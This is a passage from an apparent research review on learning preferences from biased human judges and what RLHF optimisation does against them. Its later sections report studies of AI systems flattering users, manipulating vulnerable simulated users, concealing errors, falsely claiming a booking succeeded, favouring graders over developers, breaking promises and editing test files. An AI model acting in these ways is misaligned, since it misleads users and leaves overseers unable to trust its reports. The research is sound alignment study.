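The most direct approach is to assume that the judge has specific faults. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) assumes false beliefs and a form of impatience called hyperbolic discounting. In its simplest version, a person divides the value of a reward by 1 plus the delay in days. They prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 feels like $55. They also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because these feel like $3.44 and $3.23, but when day 30 arrives they switch to preferring the $100.

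The algorithm considers many possible people, who differ in their tastes, beliefs and impatience, in how randomly they act, and in whether they foresee their own changes of mind. For each possible person, it calculates the probability of the actions it has observed, then gives more weight to the people who were likely to act that way.

In one test, a fictional person went out to eat three times, choosing a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. On the way to the café, they took a long detour that avoided a doughnut shop. An algorithm that allows only for random errors infers that this person prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' algorithm gave a 59 per cent probability that the person prefers the café, since someone who expects to give in to temptation has a reason to take the detour. Of 50 people shown the same three trips, 54 per cent also said the person prefers the café, which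 is too close to an even split to show that people generally reason this way. The comparison also tests the algorithm only against human opinion, because a fictional person has no real tastes.

Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. Shah and colleagues describe a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month early, and still loses sleep over it and misses the deadline. The student's mistake was underestimating the work, but an algorithm that assumes the student is impatient might infer that they enjoy long nights of writing, and delete the draft so they can have more of them.

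### Learning the bias instead

Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans, so that they didn't have to choose a bias in advance. In one version, they trained the network on tasks with known rewards, froze it, and searched for the rewards that would make it reproduce the person's behaviour in other tasks. In another, they knew none of the rewards and kept the network close to optimal planning while it learned. They tested both versions on simulated people who moved around small grids and had faults such as overconfidence or shortsightedness.

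Learning the person's planner gave better estimates of the rewards than assuming the wrong one. But the network could only approximate planning, and the resulting errors were much larger than the benefit, even when some of the rewards were known. Exact planning with a slightly wrong model of the person worked better. Networks have improved greatly since 2019, so the comparison might have a different result now. But a better network would still need one of the assumptions for choosing between explanations that fit the person's behaviour equally well.

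### Mistakes can be informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found in simulations that an algorithm can sometimes learn more from irrational behaviour than from rational behaviour if it has an exact description of the fault. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality by changing parts of the standard equation for optimal planning. The algorithm observed 30 moves and had to infer which of 64 possible reward functions lay behind them. For seven of the eight faults, it inferred the reward better from irrational behaviour, provided the fault had the right strength. At many other strengths, especially the extremes, the fault made inference worse.

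This happens because rational behaviour is often the same under different rewards. In one of their examples, a rational driver merges and stays in lane whether or not they care much about speed. A shortsighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake on the wrong side, while one who doesn't care much about it stays in lane, so their behaviour reveals the preference.

Preference labels have the same property. Suppose A is better than B by either 0.1 or 3. A perfect judge always picks A in both cases, so the labels don't show which case holds. A judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 picks A 52 per cent of the time in the first case and 95 per cent in the second. Training that removed all of a judge's errors would therefore remove the evidence about how much better A is.

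*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related result for people who are still discovering their own tastes, such as a viewer who tries several kinds of film. If we assume only that the viewer's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, an algorithm can learn which kind they like best but not how much they like the others. Someone who ends up watching only thrillers, for example, never shows how they feel about comedies. If the viewer instead settles into choosing according to a Boltzmann model, the many-option version of Bradley-Terry, the algorithm can also learn how much more they like one kind than another. With β = 1, a viewer who watches 2.7 thrillers for every comedy values thrillers 1 unit more than comedies. This calculation requires knowing β.

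These benefits depend on the right model of the person. Chan and colleagues report that treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy can give worse estimates than ignoring their behaviour. Identifying the kind of bias but getting its strength slightly wrong still worked better than assuming noise.

### How errors in the model grow

Whether a small error in the model matters depends on how much of the difference the labeller notices. Rearranging Xing's equation for a label gives:

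true difference = (log-odds − default) / attention multiplier

Suppose 52.5 per cent of people choose A over B, so the log-odds are 0.1. The inferred difference then depends on what the developer assumes about the default, which is the tilt towards A that has nothing to do with its value:

| Assumed default towards A | Inferred difference if the multiplier is 1 | Inferred difference if the multiplier is 0.02 |
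|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.1 | −5 |

Modelling the judge is least reliable when labellers notice little of the difference between two answers, which is also when their labels most need correcting. A default of 0.1 only turns a 50–50 choice into 52.5–47.5, and misjudging the default by that much hardly affects the estimate when labellers notice most of the difference. When they notice a fiftieth of it, the algorithm has to multiply what remains by 50, which also multiplies any error in the assumed default and can make a very good answer look very bad.

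Nearly unanimous labels cause a different problem, because the log-odds become very sensitive to small changes in agreement. A rise from 60 to 61 per cent increases the log-odds by only 0.04, but a rise from 98.5 to 99.5 per cent increases them by 1.1. If one person in a hundred presses the wrong button and the model doesn't allow for it, the algorithm will seriously underestimate large differences.

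### Varying the rationality coefficient

A more modest approach keeps the usual formula but gives different judgements different values of β. People may compare two routes reliably, for example, but give poor demonstrations with an awkward controller. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* therefore estimates β separately for each type of feedback, using 20 responses from a real or simulated person following a known reward function. When simulated people followed the Boltzmann model, this worked almost as well as knowing the true β.

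The paper also explains why overestimating β is more harmful than underestimating it. Suppose a labeller slips and picks an option whose true reward is 2 lower than the alternative's. Under the true reward function, this mistake has a probability of 12 per cent if β = 1, but only 0.25 per cent if β = 3. With β set to 3, a single slip therefore makes the algorithm almost rule out the true reward function.

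Fitting β helped when the simulated people had a shortsighted bias but not when they had an optimistic one. Even where it helped, it often did far worse than an algorithm that knew the bias. In a study of seven real people, fitting β improved the rewards learned from demonstrations, which the researchers had deliberately made difficult, but made little difference to those learned from easy comparisons.

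Horter and colleagues set β separately for each comparison. A language model estimates the probability that the labeller's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and β is close to 1 when that probability is low and falls towards 0 when it is high. They tested this on questions designed to provoke 29 biases, with simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. A model trained with a fixed β gave the correct answer about 1.7 per cent of the time, and one trained with the varying β did so 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 42.4 per cent before this training.

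Lowering a label's β weakens the label but never reverses it, so if every labeller chooses the wrong answer, no set of positive β values can put the correct one ahead. When two answers start with equal scores, each label shifts them in proportion to its β. If wrong labels outnumber correct ones three to one, the correct answer ends up ahead only if its labels have more than three times the β of the wrong ones.

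The language model supplies the information about which labels to trust. For the 21 biases that it detected with more than 85 per cent accuracy, the gain over the fixed β exceeded 80 percentage points. For the four that it detected less than 55 per cent of the time, the gain was at most 1 point. The researchers also used 20 questions with known answers per bias to find cases where the language model tended to pick the wrong answer as the biased one, and reversed its scores there. They compared the method only with fixed and random coefficients, so it is unclear whether it is any better than discarding the human labels and training on the language model's verdicts.

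### A cognitive model of context effects

In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues replace the Bradley-Terry formula with a theory of how people compare options. They assume that a person gets noisy impressions of each option's overall value and of which option is better on each attribute. The person combines these impressions into the best available estimate of each option's value and picks the option with the highest estimate.

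This can produce the attraction effect even though the person's values stay fixed. In their example, 30 per cent of people choose a London trip with free coffee over a Paris trip, and 40 per cent choose it when a London trip without coffee is also on offer. Under the theory this shift is reasonable, because when one option clearly beats another, that is some evidence that it is good. An algorithm built on the theory can allow for the effect. The exact calculation is too slow to repeat for every candidate reward function, so the researchers trained neural networks to approximate it.

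One of their tests used people's judgements of which of two voting districts was more compact. They fitted several models to these choices and checked the resulting scores against rankings of districts that participants had made separately:

| Model | Error in predicting choices (lower is better) | Agreement with separate rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 3,432 | 0.16 |
| Context effects learned from data | 3,305 | 0.29 |
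| Cognitive model | 3,371 | 0.62 |
| Cognitive model plus learned effects | 3,276 | 0.53 |

An agreement of 0 means the two rankings are unrelated, and 1 means they have the same order. At 0.62, the two rankings put about 81 per cent of pairs in the same order, compared with 58 per cent for Bradley-Terry.

The second model predicted choices better than the cognitive model but agreed much less with the rankings. It is flexible enough to explain a choice by context when the real cause is value. A developer who chose between them by accuracy on unseen labels, the usual way to compare reward models, would have picked the one with the worse account of what people thought.

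There were only six sets of rankings, however. The researchers also had to restrict the context effects in advance to get scores that matched the rankings, partly using their own knowledge of the model. On a dataset about cars, the cognitive model had no advantage over learned context effects. It also needs a list of attributes for every option. De Peuter and colleagues say it could handle a language model's answers if someone supplied such a list, but it would leave out how people read and interpret the text.

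### Response times and gaze

More data about each judgement can replace some of the assumptions. In the drift-diffusion model, two people can both be right 73 per cent of the time but differ in how they decide. One gathers evidence quickly (a drift of 0.5) and stops early (a threshold of 1), taking 0.92 units of time on average. The other gathers evidence half as fast and needs twice as much before deciding, taking 3.70 units on average. Response times can therefore distinguish the two people when their labels cannot.

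But the drift depends on both the labeller's skill and the difference between the options. Response times therefore can't show whether the options are nearly equal or the labeller can't see the difference, unless the developer knows the labeller's skill on that kind of comparison. Measuring that skill again requires examples with known answers. For long texts, much of the response time is also spent reading.

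Eye tracking records what a person looked at. In the experiment with tilted bars that Xing reanalysed, each extra second spent looking at one bar rather than the other went with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it. For two equally good bars, that would raise the chance from 50 to 71 per cent. The effect was nearly as large as the 1.14 for one step in actual quality. Subtracting the effect of looking time automatically would be a mistake, because people may look longer at a bar they have already started to prefer.

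For text, gaze data could be used more simply, to show which sentences a labeller skipped. If a labeller never looked at the sentence that recommends a dangerous drug, the developer knows that the label doesn't include a judgement of that sentence. The gaze data wouldn't show what the labeller would have thought of it, but the developer could ask again.

### Allowing preferences to be circular

All these methods still estimate a single reward scale, but another family of methods does without one. Xing cites Nash learning from human feedback (Munos and colleagues, 2024) as an example. The developer fits a general preference model, which takes two answers and predicts how often people choose the first, without scoring either. The system then learns to produce answers that no alternative beats more than half the time. This is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which each side tries to produce the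 answer that people prefer.

This corrects the error in Xing's example of three answers, where the Bradley-Terry model ranked B first although most people preferred A to both of the others. Under the new rule the system always gives A.

When the preferences really are circular, the solution is a mixture of answers. Suppose people choose A over B 60 per cent of the time, B over C 70 per cent, and C over A 60 per cent. The system should give A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. Each answer wins half the time against this mixture.

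A general preference model describes what people choose, which may differ from what they would value if they noticed everything. If 73 per cent of labellers choose the worse of two answers because it is longer, the system will learn to give the longer one. The approach preserves circular preferences that people would defend. When preferences are circular because of uneven attention, it may find the best answer, as it did with A, but only because the majority was right about each pair.

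### Fitting the model to people, or people to the model

Unlike Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who tried to change how labellers choose, the methods above try to describe it. At best, such a description supplies the right default and attention multiplier for Xing's equation. With both, an algorithm can recover the true difference even when a known default, such as a bonus for length, leads most labellers to choose the worse answer.

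But if the multiplier is zero, no model of the judge can recover the difference without new information, for example from a display that makes it visible or from someone who knows what to look for. A good model still lets the algorithm treat the difference as unknown instead of zero.

Changing the labellers can raise the multiplier itself, but it may also replace their judgement with the developer's. People trained to use partial return followed the rule without fully agreeing with it. Modelling lets people judge in their own way, but the developer still decides what counts as a bias. If labellers prefer longer answers because they want the detail, subtracting the effect of length removes something they value. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism, but say they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally.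 That defence is reasonable for the Linda problem, which has a correct answer, but much weaker for a choice between a blunt reply and a tactful one.

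## What happens when an AI system is optimised against judges with these limits?

The errors discussed so far are in labels on a fixed set of outputs. Developers use such labels to train a system, and training moves the system towards whatever scores well, including outputs that people overrate. An error that affects few outputs in the dataset can therefore affect many of the trained system's outputs.

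### How selection finds errors

Suppose 2 per cent of the answers a model might give are bad but look better to the judge than any good answer. A developer who checks the judge on randomly chosen answers will find few mistakes. Now suppose the system writes 50 independent answers and returns the one the judge rates highest, a method called best-of-N sampling. If the 50 include any of these bad answers, the system will return one of them. The chance that they include none is 0.98^50, or 36 per cent, so the system returns one of these bad answers 64 per cent of the time.

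| Answers to choose from | If 2% are deceptively bad | If 0.1% are deceptively bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 18% | 1% |
| 50 | 64% | 5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

This assumes that bad answers are equally likely on every prompt. If instead all answers to 2 per cent of prompts are bad and all answers to the rest are good, choosing among 50 answers makes no difference. Real systems presumably fall in between.

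RLHF usually changes the model itself instead of choosing among many answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version, in which training maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The trained model then gives each answer with a probability proportional to:

original probability × e^(strength × reward)

The strength rises as the penalty weakens. If the 2 per cent of answers that are bad score 1 point more than the rest, their share rises to 13 per cent at a strength of 2, 53 per cent at 4, and 89 per cent at 6.

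Judges' consistent errors cause most of the harm, because random errors largely average out. Failing to notice a problem can be as harmful as favouring the wrong answer. If labellers can't tell that a drug combination is dangerous, the system gets no reward for avoiding it, and labellers will prefer an answer that recommends it if that answer is slightly better written.

### Sycophancy and length

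Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy in the sense of agreeing with a user's false belief. They trace it to comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. If the average log-odds in these comparisons favour agreement, and the Bradley-Terry model fits the labels, agreeing answers will have a higher average reward.

Labellers can favour agreement in most comparisons and still give corrections the higher average reward. Suppose that for nine out of ten corrections, they prefer an agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time. The tenth correction quotes a decisive source, and they prefer it to the agreeing answer 99 per cent of the time. The average log-odds of preferring agreement are then 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, so corrections have the higher average reward.

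Average scores predict only the effects of light training. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with a false belief and half correct it. Every correction scores 1, while 95 per cent of the agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5 per cent are so persuasive that they score 5. Agreeing answers average only 0.25, so training at a strength of 0.1 reduces their share from 50 to 48 per cent. At a strength of 1, the persuasive answers become the majority, and the total share of agreeing answers rises to 75 per cent. A developer who sees sycophancy fall early in training therefore can't assume that it will keep falling.

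Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions and added either a mistaken hint from the user or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. As the number of candidates grew, best-of-N sampling made the system more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest. Optimisation thus amplifies whichever tendency the reward model has, which is often to correct the user.

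The experiment doesn't show where the reward models got their preference for agreement. Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Sharma and colleagues that people tend to prefer responses that match the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness. Some labellers may like a supportive tone, and others may share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions are important, people who judge answers to their own questions should produce more sycophantic systems than independent labellers do, but Shapira and colleagues leave this as a conjecture.

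Reward models also add their own errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models' preferences with people's on altered answers to questions from Chatbot Arena. On the paper's measure, the preferences differed by more than 50 per cent for vague answers and for those full of jargon, and by about 15 per cent for answers with more structure. They also differed substantially on length and sycophancy. Where people don't share the reward model's preference, the developer has to fix the reward model.

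Length is easy to exploit because a model can add words to any answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists sycophancy and verbosity as common failures of RLHF, with verbosity meaning that wordy answers earn more reward than short correct ones. In an early case reported by Singhal and colleagues, a model trained against a reward model based on Stack Exchange users' votes wrote longer but worse answers.

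### Feedback from users

The best-known failure in a commercial product came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

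The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The changes were released together, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

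The tests before release had much the same weakness as the training. A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and automated tests of its behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

Overall approval can also hide harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users. In conversations resembling therapy, some of these users gave high ratings when the model encouraged harmful habits such as drug use. Even when only 2 per cent of users did this, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else suitable advice.

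The researchers made such users easy to recognise by describing them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, so we can't tell how often this would happen with real people. But the experiment shows why random checks can miss the problem. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing safety examples into the training helped only a little. Filtering out bad conversations with another language model helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

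### Did training teach models to mislead people?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether optimisation makes errors harder for people to catch. They trained small language models on two tasks. One was to answer a question about a long passage and argue for the answer, and the other was to write a program.

People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had the passage and three minutes to judge each answer. For the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

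| Task | Reward used in training | Change in approval (points) | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Model of judgements on this task | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading | Model of Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

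The outputs were hardly more likely to be correct than before. Judges spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540), so they hadn't become lazier. When the model answered reading questions wrongly, it gave more consistent arguments and invented more convincing evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every one of the three to five tests a judge wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on actual correctness, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

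A later attempt to replicate part of this work failed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original code had cut the passages very short. For about 86 to 88 per cent of reading questions, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward model's input didn't include the passage. The language model therefore usually had no way to work out the correct answer, and could raise its score only by making its answers more convincing.

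Chandna and colleagues repeated the training on Chatbot Arena preferences with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, it did little better than guessing, so the missing information explains much of the difference. They didn't repeat the study with human judges or retrain models on the other two rewards. In the programming task, the experiment's code had cut off about a third of the prompts and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to check.

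Wen's team replied in a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that popular training software commonly cuts long texts short, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long source.

That is a reasonable model of a judge who can't check anything, but the people in the study had the passage in front of them. Their judgements are still good evidence that training can make a model's wrong answers more convincing to people, but weak evidence that ordinary RLHF does this when a truthful answer could also score well. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports that RLHF made models more indifferent to the truth, but it tested this on two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b.

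### Judges who see only part of what happened

People who judge an AI agent often see a summary or a log instead of everything it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF rewards in this situation. It models a judge who sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and chooses based on the reward they expect given that belief. If the learning algorithm assumes the judge saw everything, it will train the agent to look good to this judge.

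Lang and colleagues prove that an agent trained in this way, if it isn't truly the best, must have at least one of two faults. The argument starts from an identity that holds for any agent, on average:

apparent reward − true reward = overestimation − underestimation

The agent that looks best has a higher apparent reward and a lower true reward than the agent that is best, so apparent reward minus true reward is larger for it. This difference equals the judge's overestimation minus the judge's underestimation, so the judge must overestimate this agent more, underestimate it less, or both. The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the judge, and that neither agent is best on both measures.

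Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when an AI system gains apparent reward by making the judge overestimate the true reward by more. In their example, an agent installs software and can hide error messages from the log. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 to the user, hiding the error costs another 1, and not attempting the installation is worth 0. A log with no message could mean that the agent hid a failure or that it never tried. If the judge thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden failure, they value the silent log at 0.1 × −6 = −0.6 and an honest error message at −5. Hiding a failure therefore looks better to the judge unless they put the chance of a hidden failure above about 83 per cent.

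In overjustification, an agent makes the outcome worse for the user so that the judge underestimates its work less. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 to the user and normally leaves no message in the log. The agent can prove its success with a long log, but having to read it reduces the value by 2. If there is no message, the judge thinks success and no attempt (worth 0) are equally likely, and so values the result at 5. The judge values the result with the long log at 8, so the agent learns to write long logs, although the user would be better off without them.

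Williams and colleagues observed something close to deceptive inflation in their simulations. Their model tried to book a trip for a user, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

An algorithm can do better if it accounts for what the judge sees and believes. In four simulated cases, standard RLHF never learned the best behaviour, while a version that accounted for the judge's beliefs learned it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the labels were consistent with more than one set of values. For instance, if a successful installation looks the same to the judge whether or not the agent suppressed errors, the labels cannot show how much the judge would object to the suppression.

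The judges in this theory weigh up their beliefs without difficulty, so showing them more could solve the problem. But a full record may contain thousands of lines, and a judge with time to read only a few is in much the same position as one who was shown only those few.

### Systems that learn what the grader wants

A system can find a judge's mistakes by trial and error, without representing the judge. It might also learn to work out what the judge rewards and act on that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this second behaviour in four successive versions of OpenAI's o3 that came from one training run and had no safety training.

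A model that follows its grader and one that follows its developers act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so ordinary behaviour can't show which one a model follows. The researchers therefore gave two copies of each model opposite beliefs by training them on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another, and the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If each copy changes its code to match the style attributed to the grader, the model is following the grader.

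Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Behaviour changed little between versions in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the later versions were not simply more responsive to the documents.

The researchers also tested honesty by requiring a model to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task.

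| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each condition, the documents described OpenAI's leadership and the grader as having opposite preferences. The late version therefore usually broke its promise when it believed that the grader wanted it to and the leadership didn't.

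These results come from one training run and mostly short coding tasks. They also don't show that models exploit people's limited attention or memory, because the grader was automated. A system that acts on its beliefs about a grader might also predict which mistakes a person will miss, including mistakes that never came up in training, but Højmark and colleagues did not test this. If they are right about the trend, correcting each grading error after a model exploits it may teach the model more about the judge without changing the model's aim.

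### What reduces the effect

The penalty for moving away from the original model, a form of regularisation, limits how far training can exploit an error. In the earlier example, reducing the optimisation strength from 6 to 2 cut the share of bad answers from 89 to 13 per cent. But the penalty also limits real improvements, because it applies to every change in behaviour.

A more targeted penalty lowers the score only of answers that agree with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest such penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. In the example with a few very persuasive answers, subtracting 1.12 points from every agreeing answer keeps their share at 50 per cent when the strength is 1. The method depends on detecting agreement reliably, which is difficult when a user only implies a belief. The model may also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira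 and colleagues did not test the penalty, but note that Papadatos and Freedman had reduced sycophancy with a similar one.

Developers can also collect new labels during training, as Christiano and colleagues did. This helps when the reward model overrates an output that people can see is bad, but not when people overrate it too, because the new labels will contain the same error.

Checkable rewards avoid this problem where a right answer exists, and a few may be enough. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve problems using its own evaluations of its answers as the reward. Accuracy rose at first, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that it would then approve. Including the correct answer for 10 per cent of prompts, or even 1 per cent, prevented the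 collapse.

Automatic checks have loopholes too. Højmark and colleagues also studied two models that had learned, while training on programming tasks with automated tests, to edit the test files instead of solving the problems.

The right remedy depends on why the bad outputs score well. To find out, a developer can give the trained system's highest-scoring outputs to careful, well-paid judges who have all the relevant information and plenty of time. If these judges reject an output, the fault lies in the reward model or the original labelling, and better data or a better-fitted model may correct it. If they approve an output that later turns out to be wrong, more labels of the same kind won't help, and the judges need assistance or an easier question.

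## Can a different task or help for the judge raise the ceiling?

People who can't tell which of two long programs is safer may still be able to check whether one marked line does what it should. A developer can accept labellers' limits and change the task, rather than try to change how they judge by training them to follow a preference model. The developer can choose easier comparisons, allow more time, split a judgement into parts, or have AI systems point out what to check. Sometimes the developer can do without human labels.

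### Choosing questions that people can answer

Suppose a household robot must learn how fast its owner wants it to move, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely. An algorithm that tries to rule out as many possibilities as it can may ask the owner to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. A correct answer would halve the range, but the owner can't see the difference. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to criticise volume removal, a popular method. The paper proves that showing the same behaviour twice gets the highest possible score under that method, although the answer would reveal nothing.

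They propose choosing the question with the largest information gain:

information gain = uncertainty about which answer the person will give − the person's own average uncertainty when answering

Suppose half of the candidate reward functions favour option A and half favour B, so the algorithm's uncertainty is 1 bit. If the person would choose at random whichever reward function they had, their own uncertainty is also 1 bit and the algorithm gains no information from the answer. If they would choose correctly 88 per cent of the time, it gains 0.47 bits. Provided the owner prefers the speed closer to their ideal, a choice between 2 and 8 metres per second shows whether that ideal is above or below 5, as a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 would. Most owners could answer the question about 2 and 8.

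Bıyık and colleagues tested this with 15 people in two simulations and 12 people watching a real robot. Participants found the information-gain questions easier than the volume-removal questions in all three settings. In the simulations, they also preferred the behaviour that the algorithm learned from the information-gain questions.

However, the algorithm uses its preference model to predict which questions are easy. The Bradley-Terry model treats any pair with a large difference in reward as easy, including two medical answers that differ in a drug combination few people notice. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as its model of the person.

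Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, add the difficulty of evaluation to the model. They consider a person who accepts or rejects changes that an AI assistant proposes, for instance to a program:

log-odds of accepting = κ × (gain in value − ρ × burden)

The burden grows with the size of the change. The number ρ sets how strongly the burden counts against a proposal, and κ sets how decisively the person responds. A person may therefore reject an excellent change because it would take too long to inspect. In one of the paper's examples, the gain equals the size of the change, the burden is its square, ρ is 0.5 and κ is 1:

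| Size of change | Gain in value | ρ × burden | Chance of acceptance | Information about ρ (relative units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 18% | 12.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 2% | 4.5 |

The person's response to a change of size 3 reveals the most about how much they can evaluate, although they will probably reject it. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the most informative size is always one the person is more likely to reject than accept. An assistant that only tries to get its proposals accepted will therefore learn less about the person's limits. The researchers tested their method only on simulated users.

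Easy questions may leave out the cases that matter most. This does little harm when a few numbers determine the whole reward function, as Bıyık and colleagues assume, because answers about easy cases then determine the reward in hard cases too. We can't make that assumption for language models. Reliable labels on short medical answers may be little help in judging a forty-page treatment plan. Someone may approve a hundred small changes to a program because each looks fine, and never judge the resulting program.

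### More time, practice and expertise

In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, participants saw an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, which they knew was usually right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They got 74 per cent right, slightly less than the 75 per cent they would have got by copying the AI's answers. Half the participants also received AI-written suggestions of what to look up, which didn't help. Those who joined later could earn $15 for each correct answer, and they scored about the same.

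Practice and extra judges helped more in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025). People used the web to check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Individual accuracy was 75.1 per cent at first and 82.7 per cent in a later round with the same pool of people, though the better judges may have been more likely to keep taking part. In the first round, a majority vote among five or six people raised accuracy to 80.6 per cent. If their errors had been independent and equally likely on every sentence, a vote among five would have reached about 90 per cent, so people probably often made mistakes on the same sentences.

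Narrower criteria can help by specifying which quality to judge, and separate ratings can convey more information than a single rating, as they did for Miller's listeners. But people and AI systems still have to interpret each criterion. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), AI auditors checked 300 solutions to science problems for shortcuts that avoided the skill the problem was meant to test. Auditors based on Gemini and Claude each flagged about 26 per cent of the solutions, while one based on GPT-5.2 flagged 46 per cent.

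Experts also make mistakes on problems in their own speciality. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations and their answers from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access and no human hints, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 each.

The researchers had initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions, and Astra's answers were right once these were corrected. If a developer had rewarded agreement with the original solutions, training would have penalised correct answers.

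The specialists could recognise their errors once they rechecked their work after seeing a conflicting answer. Comparing answers can't reveal a mistake that the specialist and the AI share. Some of the specialists had used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

### Checking one part at a time

A developer can split a long answer into separate claims and have people check each one, rather than asking them whether the whole answer is accurate. Jain and colleagues' AI assistant split even single sentences into claims and searched for evidence about each. With the claims separated, nobody has to keep the whole answer in mind, and different people can check different claims.

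But small error rates add up when an answer makes many claims. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, and checkers catch 80 per cent of false claims but also flag 5 per cent of true ones. An answer with no false claims then has only a 36 per cent chance of passing every check. If a second person must independently confirm each flag, 95 per cent of such answers pass, but the two checks catch only 64 per cent of false claims.

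Checking each part separately also misses some faults. Every sentence of a medical answer can be true while the answer leaves out a dangerous drug interaction. Two clauses of a contract can each be reasonable but contradict each other. A contract with 40 clauses has 780 pairs to check and 9,880 groups of three, so splitting the work doesn't avoid the rapid growth in combinations that makes some choices intractable.

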